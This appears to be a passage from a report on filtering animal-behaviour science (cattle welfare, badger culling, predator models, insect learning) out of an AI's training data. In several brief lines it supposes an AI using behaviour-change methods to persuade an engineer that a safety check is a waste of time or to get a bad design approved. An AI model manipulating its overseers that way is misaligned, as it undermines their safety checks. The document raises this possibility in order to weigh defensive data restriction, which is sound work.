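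#### Fences that cattle hear

A virtual fence is a boundary on a map. Each animal wears a satellite-tracking collar that plays a warning sound at the boundary and gives an electric pulse if the animal keeps going. The system depends on conditioning. Cattle have to learn that the sound predicts the pulse and that turning back prevents it, and until they do, they get shocks they don't know how to avoid.

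Researchers track the learning with a success ratio, the share of warnings that do not end in a pulse:

success ratio = (warnings − pulses) / warnings

*Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy* (Pinto, Bodt and colleagues, 2026) followed 171 beef cattle for 12 days. The ratio rose from 0.50 on the first day to 0.83 on the last. The cattle received 3,817 warnings and 1,544 pulses in total. Differences between individuals accounted for 39% of the variation in the daily ratio, so a herd average can hide a few animals that are faring badly.

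de Bruijn, Burgers and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake*, compared virtual and electric fences for 64 dairy cows. Cows with virtual fences went from one or two pulses a day in training to about one every five or six days by the fourth week. Fence type had no detectable effect on cortisol or milk yield. The trial also revealed a problem that came from herd behaviour. When the collars did not all switch off together at milking time, cows whose collars were still active followed the others towards the barn and got shocks on the way.

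#### Training the people who handle animals

Cows, pigs and chickens that fear people tend to produce less. *The Animal-Human Interface in Farm Animal Production*, a 2022 review, reports that farms with more fearful animals tend to get fewer piglets per sow, less milk and fewer eggs. Slaps, shouts and sudden movements make animals more fearful, and such handling is common. *An Investigation of Dairy Cattle Welfare in Commercial Iranian Farms* reports that workers both hit and shouted at cows on 37 of 60 farms.

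Hemsworth, Coleman and colleagues (2002), in *The effects of cognitive behavioral intervention on the attitude and behavior*, trained workers on commercial dairy farms, 29 in one experiment and 94 in another, to change their beliefs about cows as well as their habits. In the first experiment, trained workers used fewer rough actions, and their cows let people come closer before moving away. But on 36% of the farms in the training group, the average distance at which cows moved away did not shrink. Milk yield rose in the second experiment. In the first, it was higher only on farms where the cows had become less fearful.

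A report from Meat & Livestock Australia describes a similar course at three sheep feedlots. Cortisol fell at all three, and growth improved by about a third at two. The researchers measured different sheep before and after the course, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

Research on training stockpeople is probably the most useful work in this field to farmers and the most worrying to an AI developer. *Investing in stockpeople is an investment in animal welfare and agricultural sustainability* draws on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how attitudes lead to actions. The training is a tested method for changing what workers believe so that they act differently. An AI could use the same method to persuade an engineer that a safety check was a waste of time.

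### Measures that need less behavioural science

If a developer removes this research, the main candidates to replace some or all of it are movement sensors, injury scores, hormone levels and production records.

#### Movement sensors

Accelerometers in a collar or ear tag can record when an animal moves, eats or rests. De Bruijn and colleagues used ear sensors to log the feeding, rumination, activity and inactivity of 64 cows around the clock, which no human observer could do. Such sensors can detect illness early, because sick cows often eat and ruminate less. In a 2014 test by J. P. Bikker and colleagues, an ear sensor's records matched those of human observers much more closely for rumination than for general activity.

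Satellite collars are also precise. Pinto and colleagues measured an average error of 1.18 m while a collar was moving and 0.99 m while it was still. But a record of a cow standing 10 m from a boundary can't show whether she fears the boundary or has found good grass. Long inactivity could mean contented rest, pain or boredom. Someone has to watch animals in each state before sensor data can be used to distinguish those states.

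#### Injury and lameness scores

Scores for wounds, lameness and sore feet record harm directly, and an AI could learn to use them from veterinary medicine. Nielsen and colleagues recommend several for slaughterhouses, including scores for wounds, breast blisters, plumage damage and inflamed footpads. Some countries already score footpads automatically, although they note that the reliability of these systems remains largely unclear. They also warn that slaughterhouse measures miss some of the problems on farms; a hen that had nowhere to nest, for example, may arrive with no visible injuries.

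A welfare score can improve while the underlying problem remains. Trimming turkeys' beaks reduces the damage they do to each other but doesn't stop the pecking, so an AI that judged barns by wounds alone could conclude that trimming had made the birds content.

A lameness score does not show how much a bad leg hurts, so it took a preference test to find out whether lameness is painful. In 2000 T. C. Danbury and colleagues let meat chickens choose between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamest ate the largest share. This suggests that lame birds are in pain as well as clumsy.

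#### Hormones

Cortisol rises with stress, but also with exercise and excitement. *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing* (Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.6 picograms of cortisol per milligram of hair in heifers with virtual fences and 11.6 in those with electric fences. The virtually fenced heifers also gained less weight, 85 kg on average against 111 kg. Both results suggest worse welfare with virtual fencing, but the study found no significant difference in behaviour.

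None of this evidence is conclusive. The electric fence lost power for two weeks, which let the comparison group into fresh grass, and hair colour can affect cortisol readings. The behavioural comparison used group observations from only five days, so it could easily have missed a difference. The hormone result justified a closer look at the heifers, but it could not show whether anything was troubling them or what it was.

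Hormone measurements may also fail to show a difference that is visible in behaviour. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* reports that a more interesting environment reduced repetitive behaviour such as pacing. But cortisol products in the young minks' droppings did not differ between types of housing before the researchers exposed the animals to a stress test.

#### Production records

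Milk, growth and death records are cheap and cover every farm. A sudden drop in milk or growth usually means that something has gone wrong, but it does not show what. In one experiment on dairy cows, animals that people handled roughly gave 16.7 kg of milk a day, while gently handled ones gave 18.0 kg. Of the roughly handled cows, 48% were lame, compared with 6% of the others. An AI with only the production and lameness records would probably suggest new flooring or a different diet. The cows' behaviour pointed to the handling, because the roughly handled ones kept 4.7 m away from people, more than twice as far as the others.

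### Can behaviour reveal feelings?

The value of the lost research depends partly on whether behaviour can show what an animal feels, which has long been disputed. Sceptics point out that nobody can check these inferences. In most judgement-bias studies, researchers assume that a treatment made the animals feel worse and then look for pessimism. If they don't find it, either the test failed or the treatment was too mild, and they have no independent way to tell which.

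Judgement bias may also have explanations other than mood. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* proposes that an experience can change how strongly an animal responds across a range of cues. A study of wild New Zealand robins, *Toutouwai display positive judgement bias when tested in the wild*, notes that researchers still disagree about which inner states, including motivation, are responsible. A hungry animal might risk responding to an ambiguous cue because it wants food, whatever its mood.

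The best reply comes from drug studies, because people can report how a drug makes them feel. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined animal studies and found that drugs generally shifted judgement in the direction predicted by their effects on human mood. However, antidepressants that act on the adrenergic system, which responds to adrenaline and related chemicals, made animals more pessimistic.

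Defenders can also argue that the alternatives are worse, since a racing heart, for example, can mean either terror or delight. According to *Judgment Bias Responses in Domestic Dog Puppies at 60 Days of Age*, physiology and spontaneous behaviour mostly show how intense an emotion is, while learned responses better indicate whether it is pleasant.

Sceptics argue that research on animal emotion does not measure what it claims to, and if they are right, an AI would lose little without it. The biologist Marian Dawkins has argued that welfare science can largely manage by asking whether animals are healthy and whether they have what they want, and an AI could still address both questions after the light cut. If the research does measure emotion, the light cut removes judgement-bias tests, one of the few ways to tell good moods from bad. These tests often need more animals than researchers can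 afford and seem to work poorly in females, so farmers would lose little today, though they would lose more if the tests improved.

The developer could not easily keep the tests and leave out the psychology. The strongest support for the tests is the evidence from drugs, which is convincing only because people have described their own moods. A restricted science AI is supposed to lack that kind of data.

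### Which welfare questions an AI could still answer

| Question | Light cut | Middle cut | Vertebrate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the animals ill, injured or lame? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much space do they need? | Yes | Partly | Only the space their bodies take up |
| What do they want, and how much? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Why do pigs bite tails? | Yes | Partly | No, though it could count wounds |
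| Can cattle learn a virtual fence safely? | Yes | No | No |
| Are they afraid of the people who handle them? | No | No | No |
| Are they in a good or bad mood? | No | No | No |

The entries for the light cut assume a careful filter. The mink experiment belongs with research on what animals want, but its summary mentions suffering and frustration, so a keyword filter for emotion would probably delete it. The middle cut would keep simple preference tests and remove demand tests that rely on training, such as those where an animal learns to press a lever. It would also keep research on how turkeys forage and flap their wings, but not on how far apart they like to stay.

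An AI with the full cut would give the same answers about cattle, pigs and poultry as one with the vertebrate cut. Its answers would differ for farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, some of which the Scottish commission already counts as sentient.

Under the vertebrate cut, an AI could help keep animals alive, healthy and productive, but it could not tell whether a healthy animal was frustrated. It would therefore give poor advice on cages, crates and bare pens, which are the main subjects of the new European rules.

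The AI loses much less under the light cut, and the main practical loss is the research on how people handle animals. A developer could recover part of that by restoring the studies that measure how animals respond to rough and gentle handling, while still leaving out the questionnaires and training courses. The AI could then tell a farmer that shouting at cows reduces their milk yield, without having learned how to change the farmer's mind.

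## Ecology: how far population-level data can replace behaviour

Ecologists may be able to estimate how many foxes live in a county without watching any of them, unlike farmers, who have to watch a hen to tell how she feels. Much of ecology relies on population-level data like this, which all four cuts keep. If ecologists could work from such data alone, a developer could remove all research on behaviour without making the AI much worse at ecology.

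Population-level data may be enough to answer questions about where a species lives or whether its numbers are falling. But many of the rates in ecological models summarise what animals do, so a model can become inaccurate when the animals change their behaviour.

### Behaviour inside the equations

#### How much a predator eats

Ecologists call the relationship between the density of prey and the number each predator eats the functional response. The most common version, type II, is:

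prey eaten per day = aN / (1 + ahN)

N is the density of prey. The attack rate, a, is the area a predator clears of prey in a full day of searching. The handling time, h, is the fraction of a day it spends on each animal it catches. A predator that eats f prey in a day spends fh of the day handling them and has 1 − fh left for searching, so it catches aN(1 − fh) prey. Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives the formula.

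Suppose a fox clears 2 hectares of voles per day of searching and spends a tenth of a day on each vole. In the last column below, the voles have started staying under cover, which halves the fox's attack rate.

| Voles per hectare | Eaten per day, a = 2 | Eaten per day, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

The fox can eat at most 10 voles a day, because handling that many takes all its time. The voles' hiding hardly changes how many it eats when they are abundant, but nearly halves the number when they are scarce, which is when a conservationist is likely to be worried about a prey species.

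Each parameter combines many behaviours in a single number. The attack rate depends on how fast the predator moves, how far away it notices prey and how well the prey hide. In *Non-linear feeding functional responses in the Greater Flamingo*, handling time covers everything a flamingo does to process a seed or small animal with its bill and swallow it.

An AI could estimate both numbers without any research on foraging. Coblentz, Novak and DeLong (2025), in *Simple, Universal Rules Predict Trophic Interaction Strengths*, assume that a predator can just meet its energy needs when prey are rare, and that its feeding rate levels off near the highest prey densities it meets. The first assumption gives the attack rate:

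a = energy needed per day / (low prey density × energy per prey animal)

A predator that needs 560 kilojoules a day has to catch five prey a day if each contains 112 kilojoules. If prey density falls to one per 2 hectares, the predator has to catch all the prey on 10 hectares each day.

Coblentz and colleagues compared such predictions with 2,162 feeding experiments on animals and microbes. The predicted and measured attack rates had a correlation of 0.82 on a logarithmic scale, which is impressive given that the measured rates spanned 19 orders of magnitude. But most predictions were accurate only to within about three orders of magnitude. For the predator above, that margin would allow anything from a hundredth of a hectare to 10,000 hectares. The method is good enough to sketch a food web, but a reserve manager could not use it to decide how many foxes to remove. It did better for seven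 field studies of mammals, where the researchers had local figures for energy needs and prey density.

*Functional response predicts invasiveness but not trophic impact*, a study of freshwater fish, found that measured values help to predict which species will become invasive but not how much those species will affect the food web. A developer who chose the vertebrate cut could keep a table of attack rates and handling times but remove the papers that explain them. The AI could then calculate how many voles a fox eats today but would have trouble identifying what would change that number.

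#### How many animals there are

Even a count can depend on behaviour. To estimate the size of a population that is hard to see, ecologists often trap some animals, mark and release them, and then trap again. The standard Lincoln–Petersen estimate is:

population = M × C / R

M is the number of animals marked the first time, C is the number caught the second time, and R is how many of those have marks.

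Suppose 100 of 500 mice are marked. If the second round catches a tenth of all the mice, it catches 50, including 10 marked ones, and the estimate is 100 × 50 / 10, or 500. Now suppose the marked mice are twice as easy to catch because they have learned that traps contain food. The traps catch 20 marked mice and 40 unmarked ones, so the estimate is 100 × 60 / 20, or 300. If their first capture had instead frightened the marked mice and made them half as easy to catch, the estimate would be 900. Setting more traps would not remove the error, because it would increase the catches of marked and unmarked mice in the same proportion.

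The same uncertainty affects England's programme to vaccinate badgers against bovine tuberculosis (TB), a disease they share with cattle. Vaccinators usually set baited cages for two nights and temporarily mark each badger they vaccinate. *Vaccinating wild badgers against bovine tuberculosis* (Robertson and Benton, 2026) reports that marked badgers made up 48% of those caught on the second and later mornings. If marked and unmarked badgers are equally easy to catch, this suggests that vaccinators had already reached about 48% of the local badgers. The figure is about 32% if marked badgers are twice as easy to catch, and about 65% if they are half as easy.

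The difference matters because, according to a report to the British government, models suggest that vaccinating 30% to 40% of badgers could eventually eliminate TB among them (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, *Bovine TB strategy review update*, 2025). At 32% the programme might barely be working, while at 65% vaccinators could move some of their traps elsewhere.

Some badgers seem wary of traps. *Population Estimation and Trappability of the European Badger (Meles meles)* identified more apparently trap-shy badgers than trap-happy ones. It also discusses the possibility that culling removes the easily caught badgers and leaves the wary ones. Robertson and Benton found that traps caught fewer badgers in recently culled areas and that catches improved with each year after culling ended. Catch numbers alone can't show how much of this difference came from fewer badgers and how much from warier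 ones.

Trap responses don't always bias the data. On the island of Lundy, where nearly every house sparrow is marked, *Limited catching bias in a wild population of birds with near-complete census information* found significant bias in only two of twelve years, and unrecorded recaptures may explain some of it. *Shy or bold, all get caught* found no behavioural bias in two active methods of catching a large herbivore. Statisticians also have corrections for unequal catchability, which an AI could learn however its biology was restricted. However, *Analysis on Population Level Reveals Trappability of Wild Rodents Is Determined by Previous Trap Occupant* notes that these corrections require each animal to have its own mark, and England's badger vaccinators don't mark badgers individually.

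### Badger culling and the farms next door

Because badgers can infect cattle with TB, a simple population model predicts that killing badgers will reduce the disease in cattle. The British government tested this in the Randomised Badger Culling Trial, which ran from 1998 to 2005 and cost about £49 million. The trial used thirty areas of about 100 km² each, divided into ten groups of three. In each group, officials culled badgers throughout one area, only around infected farms in another, and not at all in the third.

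The government stopped the local badger culls after an interim analysis in 2003 linked them to more TB in cattle. In 2006 Christl Donnelly and colleagues reported that culling badgers throughout an area reduced confirmed TB incidents in cattle herds there by about 19%. But on farms up to 2 km outside these areas, incidents were about 29% more common than on farms next to unculled areas.

The researchers suspected that culling had changed how the surviving badgers behaved. Badgers normally live in groups that defend territories by fighting and leaving scent marks, which limits how many cattle and other badgers each one meets. According to the perturbation hypothesis, if culling breaks up these groups, survivors may roam further and spread the disease.

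#### Evidence that badgers roam more

In *Effect of culling on individual badger Meles meles behaviour*, Ham, Donnelly and colleagues (2019) tracked 67 badgers with satellite collars at four sites in Cornwall, one of which was later part of a cull. Culling was associated with 61% larger monthly home ranges and visits to 45% more fields. The odds that a badger would enter a neighbouring group's territory on a given night rose about 20-fold. Badgers were also active about 91 minutes less each night, which may have made them harder to shoot.

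These are large changes, but only seven of the badgers provided data from the culled site during or after the cull. Earlier results are mixed. Studies that mapped territories by feeding badgers coloured markers and finding the markers in their droppings reported larger ranges after culling. *Culling-Induced Changes in Badger (Meles meles) Behaviour, Social Organisation and the Epidemiology of Bovine Tuberculosis*, which used radio collars, found that average ranges shrank from 21.4 to 9.4 hectares in groups where culling took place, although summer ranges grew between culls.

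#### The dispute over cattle

It is much less certain that roaming badgers gave more cattle TB. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* and found insufficient evidence that culling affected TB in cattle, inside the culled areas or next to them.

In the figures they reprint, the size of the difference between farms next to culled and unculled areas depends heavily on the method. Over the whole trial, farms next to culled areas had 307 confirmed incidents and farms next to unculled areas had 263, a difference of 17%. But there were also more herds next to the culled areas. Each year there were about 6.6 incidents per 100 herds next to culled areas and 6.2 next to unculled ones, a difference of only about 7%. The rate was higher next to the culled area in five of the ten groups and lower in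 the other five. Unlike the original analysis, these simple comparisons don't account for how much TB each place had before the trial.

The original analysis estimated from the data how the number of herds affected the number of incidents. The estimate was close to zero, meaning that doubling the herds would add almost no incidents, which Torgerson and colleagues consider implausible. A model that instead assumes incidents rise in proportion to herds estimates a 10% increase in incidents next to culled areas, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9% decrease to a 33% increase.

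In *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024) defended the original conclusion. They tried a range of models, and in their preferred ones the probability that culling had harmed neighbouring herds was 93% to 98%. They acknowledged that a model with no culling effect did best on some measures of predictive accuracy. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues put the probability of a benefit inside the culled areas at 91% to 99.5%.

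Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) replied in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* that coding errors had left the adjustment for herd numbers out of several of these models. When they corrected one model, its estimate of the increase next to culled areas fell from 27% to 10%. They also objected that the original model estimated 13 parameters from only 20 data points.

Godfray and colleagues' own estimate of the benefit inside culled areas was 17% (interval 3% to 30%), and they judged the evidence weaker than it had first seemed. They did not re-estimate the effect on neighbouring farms. In the culls that farmers have run since 2013, TB fell significantly in the surrounding zone in Gloucestershire but did not change significantly in Somerset. Farmers there also had to test their cattle more thoroughly, so these results can't isolate the effect of culling.

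Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010), in *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle Tuberculosis*, found that the increase in cattle TB next to culled areas disappeared once the trial's culls ended. That fits the perturbation hypothesis, but the increase would also be likely to disappear if it had been a fluke. Culling probably makes badgers roam more, at least in some places, and this may have spread TB to cattle, but the trial is too small to establish whether it did.

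An AI with only disease records could repeat every analysis in this dispute. But the middle cut would remove research on badger territories, and without that research the AI would have had little reason to look for extra cases outside the boundary or to suspect that culling around single farms might backfire. It would also miss one advantage of vaccination, which is that it does not make badgers roam.

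### Fear of predators

Avoiding predators can harm prey even when it keeps them alive. A deer that keeps looking up for wolves has less time to eat, and a tadpole that hides from dragonfly larvae may grow more slowly. *The Many Faces of Fear* (Preisser and Bolnick, 2008) points out that most ecological models leave out these effects and assume that predators affect their prey only by eating them.

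Researchers can separate fear from killing by caging a predator or disabling its mouthparts, so that prey detect it but it can't eat them. In 2005 Evan Preisser, Daniel Bolnick and Michael Benard combined many such experiments. Fear alone produced 63% of a predator's total effect on prey populations and growth, while killing alone produced 51%. The figures add up to more than 100%, perhaps partly because the effects overlap, since an animal that hides is also harder to eat. Fear accounted for 85% of the predator's total effect on whatever the prey eat.

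Toscano, Segal and colleagues found something similar with stoneflies, insects whose larvae hunt in streams (*Predator Size Structure Fails to Alter Nonconsumptive Effects in Streams*, 2025). Prey numbers in their enclosures fell by about 30% whether or not the stoneflies could feed. But the prey could leave, so many may have moved downstream, and the total population may not have fallen.

*Cooccurrence of prey species alters the impact of predators on prey performance* cites some studies in which fear of predators added little to the effect of killing. Preisser and Bolnick's later analysis found that danger changes how prey feed more than it changes their growth, lifespan or number of young, according to *Connected Carabids*, a review of beetles that eat crop pests.

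A population model that leaves out fear may still predict prey numbers well. If ecologists fit it to past records of wolves and deer, the estimated effect of each wolf will include any fawns that were never born because female deer were too nervous to feed. The model can therefore get the total loss right even though it attributes all of it to killing. But if a manager puts up a fence that keeps wolves out while deer can still smell them, the model would overestimate the fence's benefit, because the smell could still keep deer from feeding.

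### Where behaviour-free methods do well

Species distribution models link records of where a species lives to climate, land cover and other environmental conditions, then predict where else it could live. In 2006 Jane Elith and colleagues tested 16 methods on 226 species from six regions and checked the predictions against separate surveys. The best methods worked well for many of the species. The models didn't need an explanation of why a bird prefers damp woodland, because the records of where it lives already reflected that preference.

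Population viability analysis uses birth and death rates to project a population's size and risk of extinction. In 2000, Barry Brook and colleagues tested it on 21 well-studied animal populations. They fitted models to the first half of each population's record and compared the projections with the second half. The predicted risks of decline closely matched what happened, with no significant bias.

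Such projections can expose a bad rule. Regulators sometimes treat a wind farm as harmless if it adds no more than a small percentage to birds' natural mortality. *Mortality limits used in wind energy impact assessment underestimate impacts of wind farms on bird populations* simulated the effect of such increases. A 1% increase in mortality reduced numbers after ten years by 2% to 3% in white storks and several other species, but by 10% to 24% in starlings. A 5% increase reduced numbers by 9% to 68%, depending on the species. An AI could run these projections under the full cut, but it would need to be given the number of birds the turbines kill. People can estimate that at an existing wind farm by counting carcasses, but at a planned one it depends partly on whether the birds will steer around the blades.

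Movement data can also go a long way without explanation. If animals wander more or less at random and multiply at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the speed at which an invading species spreads:

speed = 2 × √(r × D)

If the growth rate r is 0.5 a year and D, which measures how quickly animals disperse, is 50 km² a year, the front advances at 10 km a year. In 1951 the ecologist John Skellam showed that muskrats had spread at a steady speed after escaping in central Europe in 1905, as this kind of model predicts.

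Even flocks and swarms may need only a few rules. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds simulated lifelike flocks by having each bird avoid collisions, match its neighbours' direction and stay close to them. In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and other physicists used a simpler model, in which particles only copied the average direction of those nearby, with some random error. Above a certain density, the particles all began moving the same way. Young locusts in a ring-shaped arena did much the same in a 2006 experiment by Jerome Buhl and colleagues.

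However, a model can produce the right pattern from the wrong rule. In 2025 Sercan Sayin and colleagues reported that locusts do not line up with their neighbours as the particles in Vicsek's model do, and seem instead to choose targets to move towards. This may not matter for forecasting where a swarm will go, but it would matter to someone trying to break up the swarm by changing what the locusts see.

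### When fitted rates stop working

However, in 2001 Tim Coulson and colleagues argued that population viability analysis can be accurate only if the data are good and birth and death rates either keep varying as they did before or change in ways someone can predict. Predictions based on attack rates, dispersal speeds and most other numbers that ecologists estimate from past records depend on the same conditions.

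Survival and breeding rates can change within a few decades. *The demographic causes of population change vary across four decades in a long-lived shorebird* describes a population of Eurasian oystercatchers that was fairly stable in the 1980s. Its survival and breeding rates have since changed, and it has gone into a lasting decline. A projection based on the early rates would have missed that decline.

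Australia's cane toads are another example. Their invasion front advanced about 10 km a year in the decades after their introduction, but Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that it was advancing about five times as fast. By the formula above, r × D must have risen about 25-fold. Toads at the front had evolved longer legs, and later tracking found that they also moved more often and in straighter lines. A forecast based on the early decades would have greatly overestimated how long wildlife managers had to prepare.

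A computer simulation of TB in badgers has had mixed results, possibly for a related reason. In a Northern Irish trial, vets vaccinated healthy badgers and killed only infected ones, and the share of infected badgers fell from 14% to 2%, roughly as models predicted. But after the much more disruptive English trial, TB in cattle returned to nearly its old level within about five years, far sooner than the simulation would suggest. *A simulation model to predict the most efficient way to utilise operational resources when vaccinating badgers against bTB* concludes that the simulation probably brings the disease back too slowly, although something other than badgers may have caused the quick rebound in cattle.

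#### A test with shorebirds

Ecologists can sometimes avoid relying on past rates by modelling behaviour directly. Individual-based models of shorebirds simulate each bird through the winter. Every few hours, a bird goes to the patch of mud where it can eat fastest, given how much food is left and how many competitors are there. Birds that can't find enough food use up their fat and starve. The model therefore calculates the death rate, which an ordinary population model needs as an input.

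In 1999 engineers closed a barrage across Cardiff Bay in Wales, permanently flooding its mudflats, and the redshanks that fed there had to crowd in with others nearby. John Goss-Custard and colleagues used this event to test the model in a 2006 paper. They adjusted one parameter so that the model matched winter mortality before the flooding, then removed the lost mudflats from the simulation. The model predicted that mortality would rise by 3.65%, and the observed rise was 3.17%. A model with a fixed death rate would have predicted no change.

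This evidence comes from only one species at one site, but similar work on oystercatchers supports the same conclusion. Richard Stillman and colleagues tuned a model to data from an English estuary for the winters from 1976 to 1980. The model then predicted starvation fairly well in later winters, when more birds were competing for food.

The light cut would leave these models intact. The middle cut would keep the research on feeding but remove much of what ecologists know about how birds steal food from each other and drive rivals away. Under the vertebrate cut, an AI could still assume that birds feed where they can eat fastest, since this follows from natural selection, and it could estimate their energy needs from body size. But it would have to guess how much crowding slows their feeding, which determined how many redshanks died.

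### What population-level data reveal about people

Scientists use many of the same models for people. Vicsek, who had modelled flocks as moving particles, co-wrote a paper in 2000 on how crowds jam at exits when they panic. In 2006 Dirk Brockmann and colleagues tracked banknotes to study human travel and described it with a type of random walk that ecologists had already applied to foraging animals. In 2008 Marta González and colleagues analysed the phone records of 100,000 people and found that they spent most of their time in a few familiar places.

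An AI that had learned only about animal movement could therefore guess some things correctly about human movement. It might predict that a crowd will block a narrow door, or that an engineer will go home at night and return to the same office. These predictions would help it very little in getting a bad design approved. It would also learn about random walks from physics, so a score of 1 on the rubric is still right for population-level data.

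Reports that combine these data with policy are a bigger concern. Godfray and colleagues cover testing, vaccines and disease rates in cattle and badgers, so a filter for animal behaviour would probably let their review through. But it also summarises research that used interviews, focus groups and simulated purchases to find out how farmers choose cattle. Farmers cared most about whether an animal suited their farm and whether the seller seemed trustworthy, and information about TB had little influence. The review then discusses how to persuade sceptical farmers that badger vaccination works. An AI could learn more about influencing an engineer from those few pages than from all the tracking data on Cornwall's badgers. The developer would have to remove those pages separately, whichever cut it chose.

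## Whether invertebrate and plant research can stand in

Ecologists can count badgers and redshanks without studying behaviour, but they need behavioural research to explain why badgers roam and redshanks starve. The vertebrate cut removes most of that research and keeps research on insects, octopuses and plants. A developer might hope that an AI could learn general principles from what remains and apply them to a lizard or a cow. The AI would have to be able to use the remaining research to answer conservationists' and farmers' questions. That research would also have to reveal less about people than the research it replaces, or the developer would gain nothing by substituting it.

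### What carries over to vertebrates

Findings about habituation in invertebrates apply well to other animals. In 1970 Eric Kandel and colleagues studied a sea slug that pulls in its gill when touched. The response faded with repeated touches because the slug's sensory nerve cells passed a weaker signal to the cells that move the gill. An AI that knew this could probably work out the basic method used to protect shorebirds' nests in New Zealand, which was to teach ferrets to ignore the smell of birds. That would be useful for conservation, but if a developer had removed the nest trials because they also teach deception, the AI could still work out the trick from the sea slug research.

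Some foraging rules are just as general. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons divide their pecks between two keys in proportion to the food they have received from each:

C₁ / (C₁ + C₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

C₁ and C₂ are how many times the animal chooses each option, and R₁ and R₂ are how many rewards it gets from each. An animal that has had 15 rewards from one option and 5 from the other will choose the first about 75% of the time. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* reports that fruit flies also follow this rule, and do so by calculating how much reward to expect.

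Conditioning is a harder test, because an insect result can predict one thing about vertebrates correctly and another wrongly. Terao and Mizunami (2017, *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*) taught crickets to associate an odour with salt water, which crickets avoid. The crickets showed blocking, which Kamin had found in rats with a noise and a light. Someone who knew only about crickets could therefore have predicted blocking in rats.

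An AI that had studied only crickets would get the chemistry of reward in monkeys wrong and have no reason to suspect its mistake. In crickets and honeybees, dopamine carries the signal for punishment and a related chemical, octopamine, carries the signal for reward. In monkeys, dopamine cells respond when a reward is better than expected, according to *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*. Insects also differ from each other, since fruit flies use separate groups of dopamine cells for reward and punishment. In their review *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) advise caution about assuming that these systems match across species.

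### What does not carry over

Conservationists who move vertebrates often need to know about one species' upbringing, social life or fears, and insects are a poor guide to these. For example, in 2006 Nigel Franks and Tom Richardson reported that ants of one species lead nestmates to food and slow down so that the follower can keep up. This is teaching by most definitions, but nobody could learn from it how to raise a crane chick that will follow an aircraft to Florida.

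Lasting social bonds are just as hard to study in insects. Paper wasps can recognise each other's faces, but a worker wasp lives for weeks and a black rhino for decades. An AI could learn from wasps that animals treat familiar neighbours differently from strangers. That research would help it much less if a manager asked which Stephens' kangaroo rats to move together, or how long a rhino takes to accept a newcomer.

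Research on insects can show the general pattern of fear but not the details. Baciadonna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a shadow passed repeatedly over fruit flies. The flies ran, hopped or froze, reacted more strongly after more shadows, and stayed away from food for a while afterwards. Many vertebrates would do something similar. But a manager about to release captive-bred bilbies needs to know whether they will recognise a cat, which no experiment on flies can establish.

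Play also means different things in different species. In *Object Play as a Positive Emotional State Indicator for Farmed Spotted Paca*, researchers gave balls to pacas, large South American rodents farmed for meat. The pacas played with the balls, fought less and spent more time in friendly contact. Some carried a ball into their burrow, possibly to keep it from the others. Bumblebees also roll balls, so an AI that knew this might suggest giving balls to pacas, but it could not have predicted that the balls would reduce fighting, or warned a farmer to provide enough of them.

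### How far insects are from people

Much insect research, such as the work on how screwworms mate, reveals little about human minds, as a developer might expect given how distantly insects are related to people. But many researchers study insects to understand learning and emotion in general, and their papers reveal more.

#### Learning and low mood in fruit flies

A fruit fly larva has only about 120 dopamine cells. *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* traces eight of them to the part of the brain where the larva learns about smells. Four signal sugar rewards and the other four signal different aspects of punishment. Switching on certain punishment cells with light worked as a substitute for real punishment. The paper notes a "striking resemblance" to a structure in the mammalian brain.

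*Learning with reinforcement prediction errors in a model of the Drosophila mushroom body* (Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny, 2021) proposes that the fly's dopamine cells signal the difference between expected and actual outcomes. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is based on the same idea, so fly research, like rat research, links that equation to living brains.

Other fly research is explicitly about human illness. Baciadonna and colleagues describe flies that walked less, courted less and lost interest in sugar after prolonged vibration, although they still moved towards light as usual. Their brains contained less serotonin and dopamine. Antidepressants that people take, including fluoxetine (Prozac) and lithium, restored the flies' behaviour and brain chemistry. *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* discusses what work like this, including a study of honeybees, might contribute to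 psychiatry.

The main objection to reading emotion into such results comes from experiments on helplessness. In one, researchers put flies in pairs of heated chambers. One fly could turn off the heat by walking, while its partner got the same heat whatever it did. The fly without control later moved more slowly and was worse at escaping. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) point out that decapitated cockroaches can develop the same condition, so behaviour that looks like despair may not involve emotion. They add that antidepressants relieve the condition in some intact insects but would be unlikely to work in an animal whose brain had been disconnected.

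#### Pessimistic honeybees

In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (2011), Bateson, Desire and colleagues gave honeybees a version of the judgement-bias test. They trained each bee to stick out its mouthparts for one mixture of two odours, which came with sugar, and to hold them back for another mixture, which in most versions of the test came with bitter quinine. They then shook 78 of the bees for a minute, to imitate a predator breaking into the hive, and left 69 alone.

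The shaken bees responded less to the second mixture and to the new mixture most like it, but just as often to the sugar mixture, so they had not simply lost their appetite. In a separate group of bees, shaking reduced dopamine in the blood by about half and serotonin by about two-thirds. Bateson and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts this kind of result as evidence of anxiety in dogs or rats should accept it in bees, though they do not claim that the bees felt anything.

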